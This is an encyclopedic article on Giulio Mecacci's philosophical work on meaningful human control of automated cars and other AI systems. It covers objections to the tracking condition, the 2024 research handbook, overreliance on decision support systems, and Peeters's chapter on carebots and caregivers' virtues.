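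The paper rejects two simpler solutions. The first is to make algorithms explainable, which may help only a few experts, and only after the event. It is also not always necessary, since a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on the road is to blame whether or not anyone can explain its software. The second is to compensate victims without proof of fault, which would give engineers little reason to be more careful.

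### Objections

Herman Veluwenkamp, a Delft philosopher who had given the two men feedback on the 2021 paper, thinks the scale contains the wrong things. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes motivating reasons from normative ones. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet, that belief and desire are her motivating reason. A normative reason is a fact that actually counts in favour of an action, so if the day stays dry, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale consists of intentions, plans and the like, which can all rest on mistakes. If a driver plans to take a road that has flooded, a car that tracks her plan will drive into the water.

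Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control must track normative reasons because the theories it is based on do. Manipulated people still act on their own beliefs and desires, but we do not hold them responsible, because they cannot recognise good reasons to act otherwise. One of the authors he criticises suggested to him that near reasons might be motivating and distant ones normative. Veluwenkamp replied that both kinds occur at every distance. He would keep the scale of distance but apply it to normative reasons.

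Veluwenkamp is right about the flooded road, but his proposal makes the commander's unlawful attack harder to explain. The weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons and ignores the good ones. If only good reasons count, the weapon seems to be out of control, and the commander might escape blame. Veluwenkamp could answer that guidance control requires only the ability to respond to good reasons, and that the commander and weapon together had that ability. The commander could then still be blamed, but engineers would have to test what a system could do as well as what it does.

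Veluwenkamp also sees a conflict with many versions of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. On these views, a reason to prevent a death is a reason for everyone. But tracking can help decide who is responsible only if the reasons belong to some people and not others.

A more basic objection is that there is no responsibility gap to close. If someone could reasonably have prevented a crash, that person is responsible, and if nobody could, the crash was an accident. Veluwenkamp counts Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller among those who deny the gaps, but according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, they accept that nobody may be culpable for some harms that AI causes and think this is neither new nor a problem. Bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms, provided that it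 reduces the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person to a minimum, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. But they reply that engineers know which precautions are reasonable for a bridge, while for AI this is still disputed. They also object to leaving the answer to technical experts, who may sincerely believe they did all that could be expected of them when the public would disagree. This is a good reply for new technology, but it will weaken as standards for automated cars settle. The distinction between four responsibility gaps is a more lasting defence, because even if someone is always to blame for a crash, a patient may still get no explanation of her diagnosis.

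Veluwenkamp points out that meaningful human control would be worth having even if there were no responsibility gaps, because it would still matter that the right person had control. He also proposed splitting the concept in two in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025).

### Use in practice

The Delft team got as far as a simulation, in which Calvert and Mecacci modelled a highly automated car that gradually learned to overtake a cyclist on a city street while balancing traffic safety against arriving on time. They had to make assumptions where evidence was missing. They also left out the influence of society's values because nobody knew how to put it into an equation, so the model covered the near end of the scale much better than the far end.

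The team had planned a large driving-simulator study of how personality affects the way drivers take back control, but the COVID-19 pandemic reduced it to two studies, each with one of the lead researchers as its only participant. Early results suggested that drivers do not always do what they intend. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward for tracking, since it is unclear why a car should meet a condition that human drivers fail. They had little feedback from real roads, although they report that their findings reached a European expert group and people working on Dutch and United Nations vehicle rules.

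Others have since adapted the scale. A white paper from SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, adds designers and policymakers to the diagram and describes how human reasons can shape a vehicle's settings. For example, an operator could make the vehicle extra cautious by lowering its top speed and increasing its distance from other vehicles. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio returned to city traffic in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, which applies the theory to how automated vehicles and people coordinate on the same streets. The paper describes a possible application but does not test it on the road. Putting the theory into practice was still the subject of a Delft thesis by Suryana (2026), *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

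## Teaching and research at Radboud University

At Radboud, Mecacci teaches bachelor's and master's students about ethics and the societal impact of AI. He also teaches Neurophilosophy in the Donders Institute's master's programme in cognitive neuroscience. On his staff page, he writes that his main ideal is to equip future professionals in both fields for "an enduring dialogue between science, technology and society".

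Neurophilosophy is a course on philosophical questions about the mind and brain science, such as whether Libet's experiment has any bearing on free will. According to Radboud University's *Study programme of Cognitive Neuroscience*, students in the two-year master's programme spend most of the second year on a research internship and a thesis. In 2018, when Mecacci was at Delft, students in every specialisation had to take Neurophilosophy. Radboud University's *Programme overview* listed it at six of the programme's 120 credits, as many as the first course in brain imaging. Students come from fields such as linguistics, behavioural science and biomedicine, so it is probably the first philosophy course for many of them.

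According to his 4TU.Ethics profile, Mecacci works from the perspective of responsible innovation and value sensitive design. In value sensitive design, engineers start from a value, derive a norm from it and turn the norm into a technical requirement. For the headset that detects drowsy drivers, they might start from privacy, derive the norm that the manufacturer may not keep recordings, and require the headset to erase them after each trip.

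This work needs engineers who can recognise a moral question in a design choice. The remedies that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci proposed in 2021 for gaps in active responsibility included training, incentives and a professional culture. An ethics course for AI students can provide early training, but the incentives and culture depend on the companies that later employ the students.

Mecacci was also an independent member of the doctoral committee for Kuilman (2025), a Delft dissertation on human control.

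### Superethics instead of superintelligence

Mecacci's most direct statement about advanced AI is *Superethics Instead of Superintelligence*, a 2020 paper with Haselager from around the time he returned to Nijmegen. They ask what future historians would think of our attempts to build ever smarter systems, the purposes we use them for and the "almost unstoppable goldrush" towards commercial products. They mention the risk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human, but they also think more intelligence is the wrong goal. Humans are already the smartest species on the planet, and in their view what we lack is the capacity to act ethically and empathically.

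Haselager and Mecacci think that we already know how to formulate ethical rules but have difficulty following them. Cognitive neuroscience can explain why people fail, and AI could use that knowledge to help them. They call such tools "moral crutches" and ask why nobody is building them. Segerdahl (2020), a philosopher at Uppsala University, writes on The Ethics Blog that they compare the idea to fitness apps, which help people exercise more regularly. For example, a manager may know that he should not judge job applicants by their looks, but do it anyway when he is tired. Software that hid applicants' photographs would help him act on a principle he already accepts.

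Segerdahl thinks ethical apps are feasible but doubts they would make anyone wiser. He imagines a shopper choosing vegetables with her eyes on her phone, and asks whether the app has made her wiser than Socrates. He worries that such apps would make people self-satisfied without teaching them much about themselves.

Haselager and Mecacci could reply that they want people to act better, and that the shopper may do so without becoming wise. They face a harder problem if software trains consumers to weigh animal welfare against effects on the climate, as Segerdahl suggests it might. Someone would have to decide how much each should count, and people who care about both disagree about that. A moral crutch therefore works best when its user has already decided what is right, as the manager has, because otherwise someone still has to work out the rule. Mecacci had faced the same difficulty with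 automated cars, when he and Santoni de Sio left the choice of reasons to public debate.

### The handbook on meaningful human control

Mecacci continued to work on traffic after leaving Delft. In a 2023 paper on city streets in *AI & Society*, he, Calvert and Santoni de Sio stress how much road users differ from one another. Coordination is difficult even at an ordinary crossing. If a car stops for anyone who might step into the road, pedestrians can hold it up for as long as they like, and if it does not, it may hit someone. A car that responded only to its passenger's reasons would ignore the people most at risk.

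The *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) extends the subject well beyond traffic. Mecacci edited it with Daniele Amoroso of the University of Cagliari and four colleagues from Delft: Santoni de Sio, van den Hoven, David Abbink and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert. In October 2024, Mecacci presented the handbook at a seminar at iHub, Radboud's research hub on digitalisation and society.

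The editors wanted to bring together philosophy and ethics, law and governance, and design and engineering, rather than defend a single definition of meaningful human control. They intended the book for people who write laws or build systems as well as for scholars. Each discipline has its own part, and a fourth part combines them. The chapters cover automated transport, software that recommends or supports decisions, robots in health care, and military AI. The editors had also planned to cover what TU Delft's *Project 6* calls "emerging applications and artificial general intelligence", but the published book does not include this topic among its fields of application.

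In their introduction, Abbink and colleagues attribute the loss of control to speed, opacity and the number of parties involved, all of which also affect automated cars. A drone pilot, for example, may have only a moment to decide whether to strike, and so rely heavily on the machine's recommendation. The companies, regulators and users involved with a system also have different interests, and technical questions become hard to separate from moral and legal ones.

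Under the law, being in control usually gives a person a duty to prevent harm and may make them answerable for it afterwards. But Abbink and colleagues point out that a court cannot declare someone to be in control merely because it wants somebody to hold accountable. The person must have been in control by an independent standard. This requirement would protect a driver whose automated car switches back to manual steering a second before a crash, since her legal duty to supervise the car does not prove that she could have controlled it. Abbink and colleagues look for this standard in the criteria that existing areas of law use.

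They also want society to control where technology is going, which they contrast with technological determinism, the view that technology is the main force shaping human life. A company could fully control each of its products while the public had no say in whether anyone should make them. Haselager and Mecacci's complaint in 2020 was about the direction of technology, since they objected to what people were choosing to build.

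Abbink and colleagues consider it speculative that AI will become conscious and take over. They acknowledge that researchers working on how to control superintelligent systems have made relevant advances, but stress that people already struggle to control AI and to decide who is responsible for it. Their example is the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. The court held only the operator liable, although the American transport safety board named the company's weak safety culture as a key cause. Mecacci's published position is therefore that superintelligence is a risk, but that the failures of existing systems and their users already need attention.

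### Relying too much on machines

Mecacci and Haselager wrote one of the handbook's chapters together. It is about people who rely too much on decision support systems, which analyse information and recommend what to do. The person formally makes the decision, but if she routinely accepts the recommendation, her control and responsibility are diluted. Haselager and Mecacci suggest that examining how an organisation uses such a system might help. For instance, a hospital may tell its doctors to question the software, but give them four minutes per patient and demand a written explanation whenever they disagree with it. The doctors will soon stop disagreeing, and better software would not change that.

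This worry also applies to the moral crutches of 2020. The software that hides photographs from the manager is fairly safe, because he still has to choose an applicant himself. But an app that tells a shopper which food is ethical makes a recommendation, which she may come to follow as uncritically as the doctors follow theirs. She also has no employer who could give her more time or reward her for disagreeing with it.

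Personal AI assistants raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, which cites the handbook, considers assistants that resemble large language models and may have access to a user's finances and plans. Technology companies intend them to manage people's affairs. Nobody supervises how a private person uses such an assistant, so its designers would have to provide many of the safeguards that a hospital could provide for its doctors.

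### Peeters on flourishing with machines

The handbook also includes *Out of control* by Peeters, one of Mecacci's colleagues at Radboud. Peeters argues that work on meaningful human control concentrates on accountability and preventing harm, and neglects how people might flourish with machines. His example is the carebot, a robot that helps look after patients.

Even if a carebot lifts, washes and comforts patients without hurting anyone, and everybody knows who is responsible for it, a young nurse may still lose something because she now spends little time with people in pain. Peeters draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who warned in 2011 that carebots could deprive caregivers of the chance to develop empathy and reciprocity. People acquire these virtues by practising them until they become second nature. An empathic nurse feels with her patients without being overwhelmed, and reciprocity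 involves a balance between giving and taking. Peeters proposes that meaningful control should include a caregiver's opportunity to practise these virtues, and with it some control over her own character.

He also criticises the Delft theory's reliance on guidance control, which he thinks requires people to reflect on their reasons before or after they act. But many morally important actions are automatic, and people who have to explain them afterwards may invent reasons.

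This reading of guidance control seems too strict. A nurse who catches a falling patient without thinking is still responding to a reason, since she would not have grabbed him if he had been sitting safely. But the point about invented reasons does count against Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy for gaps in moral accountability. A doctor may give her patient a sincere and sensible explanation that has little to do with why she trusted the system.

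Peeters believes that the physical design of a machine affects which habits people form. In the 1990s, air traffic controllers in Paris resisted a computer system meant to replace the paper strips they used to track flights. The screens showed the same written information, but a controller could hold a paper strip as a reminder or set it at an angle to signal a possible collision. A carebot might likewise do its assigned task well but remove something useful that nobody had listed as a task.

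Peeters tentatively suggests some ways to make better carebots. A robot could ask caregivers questions that help them notice emotional burnout before it gets worse. It could also bathe a patient who refuses to let someone of the caregiver's gender do it, which might prevent a conflict that would make empathy harder. Peeters wants prototypes and supervised trials first, and thinks such robots would also need support from the institutions that use them. He acknowledges a more basic doubt about how far anyone can design for virtues that are automatic and depend on the situation.

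The questions about burnout fit awkwardly with his criticism of guidance control, because answering them requires caregivers to do the kind of conscious reflection that he thinks others overrate. The answers could also give a hospital a record of its staff's emotional state. A nurse who suspected that her manager would read her answers might not answer honestly.

In their introduction, the editors present the chapter as a study of how meaningful human control can promote caregivers' virtues, and they do not reply to the objection. Peeters describes his proposal as an addition to the approach. Mecacci's earlier work partly answers the objection, since active responsibility, as he and Santoni de Sio understood it in 2021, goes beyond preventing harm. But their account concerns what designers and users of AI should do for other people, and does not cover Peeters's question of how working with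 a machine affects a person's character.

*Superethics Instead of Superintelligence* comes closer, because it is about making people behave better. But its comparisons to a fitness app and a crutch suggest different kinds of tool, since the app can leave its user stronger, while a crutch supports a weak leg without necessarily strengthening it. If Peeters is right about virtue, a moral tool is better if people eventually no longer need it.

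Peeters has since extended his concern to generative AI. In a 2025 Dutch article listed on PhilPeople, he complains that public debate about this technology largely ignores its effect on individual well-being. He asks what a care worker should do when an employer encourages her to answer patients' questions with AI.
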